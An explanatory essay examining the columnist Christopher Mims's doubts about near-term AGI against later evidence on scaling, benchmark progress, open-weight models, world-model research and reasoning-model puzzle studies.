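# Christopher Mims on claims that artificial general intelligence is near

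## The claims that AGI is near, and how Mims answers them

Christopher Mims writes "Keywords", a weekly technology column in The Wall Street Journal. According to the paper's biography of him, he joined in 2014 from the news site Quartz and has a degree in neuroscience and behavioral biology. His publisher, Penguin Random House, lists his subjects as ranging from microchips and batteries to logistics and flying taxis. Since before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he has doubted AI leaders' claims that machines will soon match or surpass human intelligence.

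Most of the argument concerns large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on them. A reasoning model is a language model also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Developers have improved these systems largely by scaling, which means using more data, more computing power and larger networks. They track the improvement with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

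Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for AGI, and companies have defined it in odd ways, as Jeremy Kahn recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (2026). OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A later contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived, but his standard was an AI that could build a billion-dollar company, and few researchers accept that standard. Without an agreed test, people can argue indefinitely over whether a forecast of AGI by a given year came true.

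### The case for AGI soon

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made an economic argument in his February 2025 blog post *Three Observations*. His first observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log" of what goes into training and running it, mainly computing power and data. Under this relation, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from 10 units to 100 adds only as much as going from 1 to 10. Altman expects "continuous and predictable gains" for anyone who keeps multiplying their spending, citing scaling laws that have held "over many orders of magnitude".

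The other two observations are meant to show why anyone would keep paying. Altman says the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and gives the example of the price per unit of text, which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He also asserts that the value to society of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If he is right, investors have no reason to stop, because even though exponentially growing spending yields only linear gains in intelligence, those gains are worth more than the spending.

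The first observation is a law of diminishing returns, and a skeptic could accept it without accepting the conclusion. Researchers usually state scaling laws as forecasts of a model's error in predicting text. Altman assumes without argument that intelligence follows the same curve. He gives no figures for the third observation, on which the economics depend. The post is otherwise more guarded than its reputation suggests. Altman imagines a software agent that can do tasks that take up to a couple of days but needs "lots of human supervision and direction", and he expects life in 2025 to go on much as it did in 2024.

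By June 2025 Altman was bolder, writing in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The title borrows a term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularize in a 2005 book, where he put human-level AI around 2029 and the merging of humans with computers around 2045, as Fortune (2026) notes. Altman argues that AI speeds up its own development, because scientists already use it to work faster and AI research is itself a science. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from a system that rewrites its own code without help. He also describes two other feedback loops, in which revenue from AI pays for more data centers and robots may one day build other robots. He predicts that systems that can work out novel insights will "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the real world "may" arrive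 in 2027.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of Claude, prefers the phrase "powerful AI" to AGI. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that he thought it possible by 2026, with five to ten years of large changes to follow. A speaker on a Pomona College podcast in April 2025 paraphrased the forecast as models "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AI that matches humans at any task in five to ten years, according to a news report cited by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's claims about AGI. The two forecasts are not strictly comparable, because Amodei's date is the earliest he thinks possible and Hassabis's is a range he expects, but the gap is still wide for people with similar access to the technology.

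Mims himself cites two more forecasts in *We Now Know How AI 'Thinks'*, his column of April 25, 2025. He writes that Elon Musk claimed in 2024 that AI would exceed human intelligence by 2026, and that Anthropic's chief security officer warned, the week of the column, that "virtual employees" would be working in American companies within a year. Both forecasts had 2026 deadlines. The second is much easier to check because it concerns what companies do with agents and needs no definition of intelligence.

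### How Mims answers

His oldest complaint is about the name "artificial intelligence". In *Why Artificial Intelligence Isn’t Intelligent*, a July 2021 column that Kanebridge News reprinted, he reports that some experts in the field think the term misleads people. Kevin Scott, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that people who hear it start thinking about their own intelligence, about what is easy and hard for them, and "superimpose those expectations onto these software systems". The economist Daron Acemoglu called the term "somewhat of a misnomer" for methods that turn very narrow tasks into prediction problems. Mims himself goes further and describes AI as "just another pile of math" that transforms one kind of input into another, "that is, software". In his view, the name encourages claims that human-level machines are close, and those claims draw in investors and mislead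 the officials who plan for the economy.

Viral Shah, who ran a company that makes programming tools for AI builders, told Mims that he enjoys the debate but would rather leave the philosophy aside. Showing that a system is badly named also does not show how capable it is, and some of the technical evidence in Mims's 2021 column is out of date. He explained there that an algorithm trained to spot cats had to start more or less from scratch on dogs. That was a fair description of many image classifiers, but it does not fit a language model, as his own later experience shows. MishTalk's *Are We Entering the AI “Cognitive Revolution”?* quotes at length a 2024 column in which Mims describes spending two weeks using AI for everything he could. He got good results from GPT-4 on both recipes and a marketing plan for a friend's business.

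He called those two weeks the most "eye-opening and transformative" experience of its kind since his first smartphone, so he does think AI is useful. But he wrote in the same column that AI almost always automates "individual tasks, not whole jobs", and that, for now, only humans think abstractly. He still held this view in January 2026, when he wrote in his newsletter, as a "First Law of AI", that AI will not take the reader's job but might make the reader "marginally more productive".

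Mims's second argument is historical. In the April 2025 column he recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, told Life magazine in 1970 that a computer would have average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Mims does not mention that Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The quotation is weak evidence, but the historical argument does not depend on it. Mims had described a broader pattern in 2021, drawing on Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute. In the early 1970s and again in the late 1980s, researchers promised human-level AI, the systems disappointed, and funding dried up in what the field calls "AI winters". Mims also listed more recent claims that AI would soon far exceed human abilities, from Mark Zuckerberg in 2015, Musk in 2020 and Altman in 2021.

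Such a record is a good reason not to take an expert's confidence as evidence. But it is little help in judging whether a particular new system will work, because the machines of 1970 and 2025 have almost nothing in common. Altman draws the opposite lesson from the past. In the June essay he asks readers to imagine hearing a forecast of 2025's systems in 2020, and he suspects it would have seemed crazier than his current predictions for 2030 do now. Each of them has picked the period that suits him. Mims uses a longer one with more failures, while Altman uses a short one that covers the technology in dispute.

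Mims also quotes Altman somewhat selectively. He quotes Altman's line that AGI is the beginning of something for which it is hard not to say "this time it's different", but leaves out the sentence just before it, which says that AGI is, in one sense, "just another tool" in a long human series. In his June 2025 column, *AI ‘The Illusion of Thinking’*, Mims reports that Altman predicts "a new social contract". Altman had written that society probably would not adopt one all at once, and that gradual changes over a few decades would add up to something big. Both quotations are accurate, and Altman's overall claim is bold, but a reader who knew him only from these columns would think he hedges less than he does.

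Mims's most distinctive argument is about whether people who hype technology believe what they say. In *What I Got Wrong in a Decade of Predicting the Future of Tech*, published on May 16, 2024, he borrows a question from the journalist Kara Swisher. When someone in technology is hyping a product, she asks "how are they lying to themselves?" rather than how they are lying to her. Mims thinks such self-deception is normal in the industry. Most startups fail, so founding one takes a degree of magical thinking, and one powerful way to convince others is to convince oneself first. "It's usually not malicious," he adds. In a summary of the column on his technology blog, Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes Mims as saying that the heads of large companies go through "this same ritual" with every big new venture.

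That theory is more generous than the one usually offered by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus argues that the industry has a vested interest in making people believe AGI is imminent, since nothing else would justify the valuations. Both explanations can be true, but neither shows that a forecast is wrong, because people with money at stake or a founder's capacity for belief are sometimes right. At most, it follows that outsiders should ask for evidence that does not depend on the speaker's conviction.

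Mims applies the same suspicion to his own work, and writes that he made "plenty of mistakes" over nearly 500 articles. He used to promote new technologies as able to upend the biggest incumbents, but now thinks large companies copy, buy or learn from their challengers too quickly for that to happen often. Early in his career he accepted the novelist William Gibson's idea that technology drives all cultural change, but he now thinks culture drives technology at least as often. The mistake he says he made "again and again" is technological determinism. The technology writer Matt Asay quotes his definition of it as the fallacy that for the next big thing to transform our lives, all it takes is "for it to be invented". Because of habit, people adopt new tools far more slowly than self-interest alone would suggest. Mims also came to see some use in investment bubbles, which waste money but leave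 a few important ideas behind. Kim Bellard, in *Getting the Future of Health Care Wrong*, thought all of these lessons applied to medicine too.

In nearly all of these errors, Mims had expected too much of new technology too soon, and a columnist who has learned that lesson will lean toward doubt the next time. That doubt may be well calibrated or an overcorrection, and the column gives no way to tell which. His main lesson also concerns how quickly people adopt technology, which is separate from what the technology can do. A company could build a system that equals a human expert and then wait years for offices to reorganize around it. Altman would agree with much of this. He wrote in February 2025 that "the world will not change all at once; it never does." But he and Mims disagree about what the machines will be able to do.

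### The experts he returns to

On that question, Mims relies on researchers. Mitchell appears in both the 2021 and the April 2025 columns. She objects to describing software in words made for minds. In recent essays, she has argued that language models may work as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules of thumb. She has also argued that they may lack a coherent world model, an internal representation of how things work that can be used for prediction and planning. Marcus, who sold an AI startup to Uber in 2016, told Mims in June 2025 that people had "finally started to understand" the flaws of reasoning models, which he regards as a dead end on the way to human-level ability. Mims's column that month also refers to Yann LeCun, though not by name, as the Meta chief AI scientist who has been "famously dismissive" of talk about superintelligence. LeCun believes language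 models have the wrong design for it.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, studies how people use AI at work. In a passage that Simon Willison (2024) reproduces, he says AI is often most useful where people are "already expert enough to spot its mistakes". Of the experts in the June 2025 column, he disagrees most plainly with its general argument. He told Mims that he would not be surprised if developers overcame the current limitations "in practice in the near future". Mims printed that, along with a short defense of reasoning models from an OpenAI spokesman, but nobody in the column argues at length that AGI is close. Mitchell and Mollick have both since endorsed Mims's 2026 book, *How to AI*, which doesn't discredit their research but makes them less independent as judges of his work.

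Mims gives no date for AGI and no probability of it in any of these columns or in the summaries of his newsletter posts from the winter of 2025–26. He comes nearest in a reply to a reader under the April 2025 column, where he wrote that to approach human abilities, AI systems would need many overlapping strategies for simulation and model-building, as well as explicit symbolic reasoning, and their underlying architecture would have to become "orders of magnitude more efficient". Because he sets no deadline for these conditions, his doubt about AGI can't be proved wrong on a known day, as Musk's forecast can. The fair way to test him is therefore on his narrower claims about how fast the models improve, how they work and how often they go wrong.

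## Has AI progress slowed?

In *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam* (May 31, 2024), Mims argued that AI was improving more slowly. He wrote that most of the gains in systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini "come down to shoving ever more data into them". Developers had by then trained their models on more or less the entire internet, and there wasn't ten times as much human writing left to use. To make up the shortfall, they were turning to synthetic data, which other AI models generate.

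Mims relied partly on Gary Marcus, who told him that synthetic data had not produced better self-driving cars and that there was plenty of evidence it would do no better for language models. Marcus also said that the previous 14 and a half months had brought only incremental gains, and that the models' core abilities had plateaued or at least were improving more slowly. Mims added that the best proprietary models were converging on about the same test scores, while free models from Meta and Mistral were catching up. He took this as a sign of a mature technology that everyone knows how to build.

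Mims cited an estimate by the venture capital firm Sequoia that the industry had spent $50 billion on Nvidia chips in 2023 and brought in $3 billion in revenue. That level of investment was based on the assumptions that AI would get "so much better, so fast", and that people would adopt it just as quickly. Mims thought the evidence was against both assumptions, though he allowed that AI might transform many jobs in the long run.

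The argument had gaps even in 2024. A shortage of text stops progress only if developers have no other way to improve their models, and Mims addressed other ways only briefly, by calling profound breakthroughs "exceedingly rare". Convergence is also poor evidence of a slowdown, since rival companies can have similar scores while all improving quickly.

James Pethokoukis (2024), in *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam or Just Heating Up?*, replied three days later for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He thought it was too early to know whether language models were a step toward human-level AI, and therefore whether they were losing steam. He conceded that Goldman Sachs had found fewer than 5 percent of firms using generative AI and expected almost no effect on US productivity growth before 2027. But half of the technology chiefs Goldman surveyed expected to put at least 5 percent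 of their budgets into generative AI within three years, compared with 12 percent who planned to do so in the next year. On the pace of progress, Pethokoukis wrote only that the technology "will improve or it won't", and he did not answer the argument about data. A reader commenting under Mims's column predicted that it would be the main example in Mims's next review of his errors.

Mims narrowed the claim over the following year. In April 2025 he wrote that performance "might be plateauing". By June he was claiming a slowdown only in "areas other than coding and mathematics". He said, without citing a source, that the latest models weren't improving there as fast as they once did.

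### How developers got around the shortage of text

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, which uses up the supply of text on the internet. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems, lets it make many attempts and adjusts it to do more of whatever worked. Rob Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that this works so well for code and mathematics because a program can check the answers automatically, so the developer can give the model a lot of feedback at little expense.

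This second stage needs problems and a way to check the answers, but little new human writing. The attempts are machine-made text, so developers did in a sense make synthetic data work, at least where a checker could separate good attempts from bad ones. Marcus did not allow for this when he doubted synthetic data. Reasoning models also use more computing power on each answer, which lets them go back when an approach fails. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, less than four months after the column. Wiblin thinks the extra computing per answer has mattered less than many people believed, which would mean that more of the improvement came from training.

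Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 come close to isolating the effect of that training. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to a Japanese summary of his post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904. On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, however, GPT-4o scores 127 and the later o1 scores 142.5, with much better results on nearly everything the index covers. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the evaluators did not run every model under the same settings, but a 15-point gap is hard to attribute to that.

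Evidence has also gone against Mims's premise that improvement came mostly from more data. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same computing power. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His account counts against Altman's view as well as Mims's, because both had described progress mainly as a matter of how much a company puts in.

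Even pretraining has not stalled. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed figures OpenAI released for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on its own codebase, so the result may not apply to ordinary prose. Radar Digital adds that improvement on measures of what the models can do has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. A defender of the 2024 column could point to the years before 2026, when pretraining improved only gradually and reinforcement learning compensated.

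### How fast the models have improved

The 14 and a half months that Marcus described began almost exactly with the release of GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and its scores mostly support him on that period. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI's best score rose 2.5 points over those months, from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 128.3 for GPT-4o, which was released two weeks before the column. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 132.3 in the same month as GPT-4o, but the margins of error for all three models overlap. OpenAI's best score then rose 14 points in seven months, to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

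Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, the month before the column appeared, and finds that the best score has since grown almost twice as fast as in the two years before. Marcus had described the recent past fairly, but Mims was wrong to project it forward.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress differently. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. By this measure too, progress looks flat in the year before the column. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and the best Claude model had about the same a year later. By March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November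 2026 update, put public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The doubling time has also been getting shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) estimated it at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and the November 2026 update put it at about 3.6 months.

Critics of the measure make good points, but none of these points shows a slowdown. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the jump in 2024 and early 2025 less impressive, but not the growth since then, which has been on longer tasks. Wiblin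 points out that the people METR times are new to the software they work on, and that a 50 percent success rate is too low for a company that wants to replace its staff. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes a third of the tasks at its horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's real ones and 41 times longer than Google's. If Naam is right, benchmarks greatly overstate the length of the real projects that companies can hand to a model. The real horizons are still growing, but more slowly than the extrapolations imply.

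Scores on individual benchmarks have risen even faster. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains, was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. This rules out a general plateau of the kind Mims suggested in April 2025. It doesn't contradict his June claim, which made an exception for mathematics.

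ARC-AGI-2 is relevant to the June claim. Its visual puzzles require the solver to work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another, so it tests neither coding nor mathematical knowledge. François Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Whatever limited models on these puzzles in June 2025 had therefore been largely overcome within a year and a half.

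But a grid puzzle has one right answer, as a mathematics problem usually does. The important distinction seems to be between work that a program can check and work that takes judgment, and coding and mathematics are mostly checkable. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR's November update supports that caution. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

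This supports only the weaker claim that models are worse at work that calls for judgment. Mims wrote that they were improving at it more slowly than before, and nobody has shown that. Wiblin, who follows these tests closely, thinks the models have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" on messy work, but he says no evaluation can show whether the gap between their performance on tidy and messy work is growing or shrinking.

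### Convergence

Mims was right that free models would stay close to the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the first publicly available proprietary model to match each one's score. On December 3, 2026, the best of these open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using other measures, puts the usual lag at about four months.

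Open models' lag behind the leading model has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Open models have stayed a few months behind a leader whose progress is speeding up. If the leaders had stalled, one would expect the open models to be catching up.

Convergence also hasn't yet turned AI into a commodity in the sense Mims meant, where nobody has an edge and the cheapest producer wins. One of his sources, the startup executive Anshu Sharma, thought the future for OpenAI and Anthropic could be dim. By Wiblin's figures, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, and it was probably selling answers for more than twice what they cost to produce. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models can do many of the same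 coding tasks that built Anthropic's business, at a fraction of the cost.

### Two forecasts that have come due

Mims reported two versions of Musk's forecast. In May 2024 he wrote that Musk had just said human-level AI was coming "next year", but it did not arrive in 2025. In October 2025, by Wiblin's account, people still found AI agents too unreliable to use for anything. In the later column, Mims reported Musk as saying that AI would exceed human intelligence by 2026. If that means before the year began, the forecast was wrong. If it means by the end of the year, it had a few weeks left in early December. Models now outdo nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but METR's results on judgment show that they do not match people across most intellectual tasks. The forecast therefore fails by the usual definition of AGI and by any stricter one, though it was closer to being right than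 it seemed when Mims quoted it.

Anthropic's security chief expected "virtual employees" in American companies by April 2026. That forecast came true if it meant that companies would give agents real work, but not if it meant that software would be able to hold down a person's job. Wiblin says that from December 2025, tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave Claude to do significant projects by itself. Around April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent built on Claude in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The agent handled day-to-day operations tolerably but did almost no long-term planning, and by July the shop's bank balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent.

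By the same standard, Mims's 2024 claim that improvement was slowing was wrong, and it was wrong within months.

### Where forecasters stand now

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he said he had changed his mind, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass every human AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

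They moved their dates forward mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. That would be an early form of the feedback loop that Altman described. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

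The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a more mundane explanation in a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, there is less reason to expect another doubling soon.

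The Forecasting Research Institute published much later forecasts in June 2026, from experts and from superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. It asked them when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, about two decades after Patel's date. They answered in April and May, before most of the mathematical results that influenced Patel's forecast, so timing may explain part of the gap. The question also covered the many occupations where no program can check the quality of the work.

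## Do language models reason or follow rules of thumb?

Mims was wrong about a slowdown, but he also argued that if language models work in the wrong way, improving them will not produce a machine with human abilities, however fast they improve. He developed this argument in three columns between October 2024 and June 2025.

The first was a profile of Yann LeCun, *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*. LeCun thought the problem was how the models are designed, so more computing power wouldn't fix it. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning had made a similar argument in a 2022 essay, writing that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Melanie Mitchell quotes that essay in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, along with the opposite view from Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI. He said in 2023 that a network that learns to predict text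 accurately is learning a model of the world behind the text.

Mims took up that disagreement in his April 2025 column, where he wrote that today's AI simulates intelligence by learning an enormous number of rules of thumb, whereas people and animals build world models. He attributed to researchers the stronger suggestion that something about the architecture is "fundamentally limiting", but he said much the same himself in his reply to a reader. The reader had compared language models to the way people revise their beliefs as evidence comes in, which statisticians call Bayesian inference. Mims answered that language models are not Bayesian and "might be more flexible and useful if they were". In the same reply, he set his conditions for human-level AI, including explicit symbolic reasoning and a far more efficient architecture.

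### A jumbled map of Manhattan

The column's main example comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used taxi records to generate millions of routes through Manhattan, wrote each one as a list of compass directions, and trained neural networks to predict the next direction. The networks were the same general type as ChatGPT but much smaller and trained on routes alone, so the results are only indirect evidence about ChatGPT.

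A network trained on the shortest routes through Manhattan gave valid directions 99 percent of the time, and 97 percent of its routes were the shortest possible. Two drivers who reach the same corner by different streets, on the way to the same place, have the same choices ahead of them, but the network scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated such cases alike. The researchers also reconstructed the street maps that the networks' routes implied, and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. To see whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the networks' error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

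Mims wrote that performance "plummeted" when the team blocked 1 percent of the roads. The researchers instead gave each step a 1 percent chance of a detour, in which they replaced the network's chosen direction with another legal one and the network had to continue from there. Valid routes fell from 99 percent to 69 percent, or to 66 percent when the researchers forced the direction the network had ranked last. The training routes averaged about 40 directions, so roughly a third of trips would have included at least one detour (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). That is more disruption than "1 percent" suggests, but the network recovered from almost none of it.

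The column omits a network that handled detours well. Vafa and colleagues trained another network on random walks through the city, and it still produced valid routes 99 percent of the time with the same rate of detours. When half of its directions were replaced at random, the figure was 97 percent. Yet the jumbled map printed in the paper came from this network, so a network can have an incoherent map and still handle detours well. Size does not explain the difference, because an equally large network trained on near-shortest routes did even worse than the first one. The difference was in the training, since random walks include many bad turns and what comes after them, which shortest routes leave out. Results were similar for the board game Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly after forced moves and one trained on championship games failed at once.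 These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the architecture itself is at fault.

Vafa and colleagues also tested some real language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on recognizing when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements. This is better evidence for Mims than the Manhattan map, although GPT-4 is an old model that was not trained to reason step by step.

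Other researchers have found world models by looking inside networks, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reviews this work. Researchers could read the state of an Othello board from a network's internal activity, and some argue that this internal board affects which moves the network makes. Karvonen (2024) found something similar in a network trained on chess games. Others examined the Othello network and concluded that its world model was fragmented. Reading internal activity can also mislead, because a network can track its location without representing how places connect. In the Manhattan study, researchers could work out the current intersection from the networks' activity more than 90 percent of the time, even though the maps made no sense.

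*Large Language Models* (2024), an economics paper, calls the evidence for world models "at best mixed". It mentions a later experiment by Vafa's group in which a network accurately predicted the movements of planets without learning Newtonian physics. It is most likely that networks often learn part of a world model and that how much they learn depends heavily on their training data.

### Arithmetic

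Mims also wrote that models learn one set of rules for multiplying numbers between, say, 200 and 210, and different rules for other ranges. He named no study, but Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe something similar in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They tested four language models on short problems such as 226 − 68, replacing the activity of one part of the network with its activity on a different problem and checking how much the answer changed. They found that about 200 artificial neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of each layer's neurons, did most of the calculation.

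The researchers could match 91 percent of these neurons to a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each has a small effect, but together they give 158 the highest score. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. The other rules partly made up for the loss.

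Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" of answers. That supports Mims, with the correction that the heuristics overlap and a single answer draws on many of them. But the models had to answer immediately, without written working, so the study doesn't show what a reasoning model does over several pages of intermediate steps. The models also read numbers up to 1,000 as single units, and the researchers say that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

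### Apple's puzzles

The June 2025 column, which also ran under the headline *Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon*, was about reasoning models. Mims based it mainly on *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by a team at Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The team gave models four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time, and used a program to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom.

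The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better while writing less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to about zero. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Even when the team gave the models a step-by-step procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same number of disks. A later test with the checkers puzzle gave the same result.

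Mims described these as puzzles that "even a precocious child could solve, with a little instruction". That is fair for the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves and which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed. It is less fair for the puzzle with eight disks, because a child would have the disks in front of them, while the model had to write out 255 moves without a mistake.

Lawsen (2025) objected within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude mostly wrote. He pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Apple had counted the models' answers to these impossible cases as failures. He also calculated that the moves for 13 disks would not fit within the models' output limit. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he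 ran only a few trials.

Lawsen was right about the river puzzle, and Apple's revised paper drops the impossible cases, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. His objection about the output limit is weaker. By his own estimate, the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and the limit is 64,000. He replies that models cut long answers short before reaching the limit. But Apple's team found that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40, and cutting an answer short does not explain an illegal move. The program is not strong evidence either, since the models had probably seen standard solutions to the puzzle in training.

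*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of Apple's tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so output length could not be the problem, and Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable versions of the river puzzle, it did far better than the models Apple tested, and it reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, which have very few solutions. Apple's finding therefore held for the disk puzzle but mostly not for the river puzzle.

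Even where models do collapse, the reason may be mundane. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that tiny errors build up over a long task until they cross a threshold and the model gives a wrong answer. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, an error rate, r, and the number of plausible ways to go wrong. If there are two such ways, the formula reduces to

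accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

When r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent for a task of length 50, 63 percent for length 100 and 22 percent for length 200. The drop would look like a collapse on a chart, but the model works the same way at all three lengths. In tests on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task.

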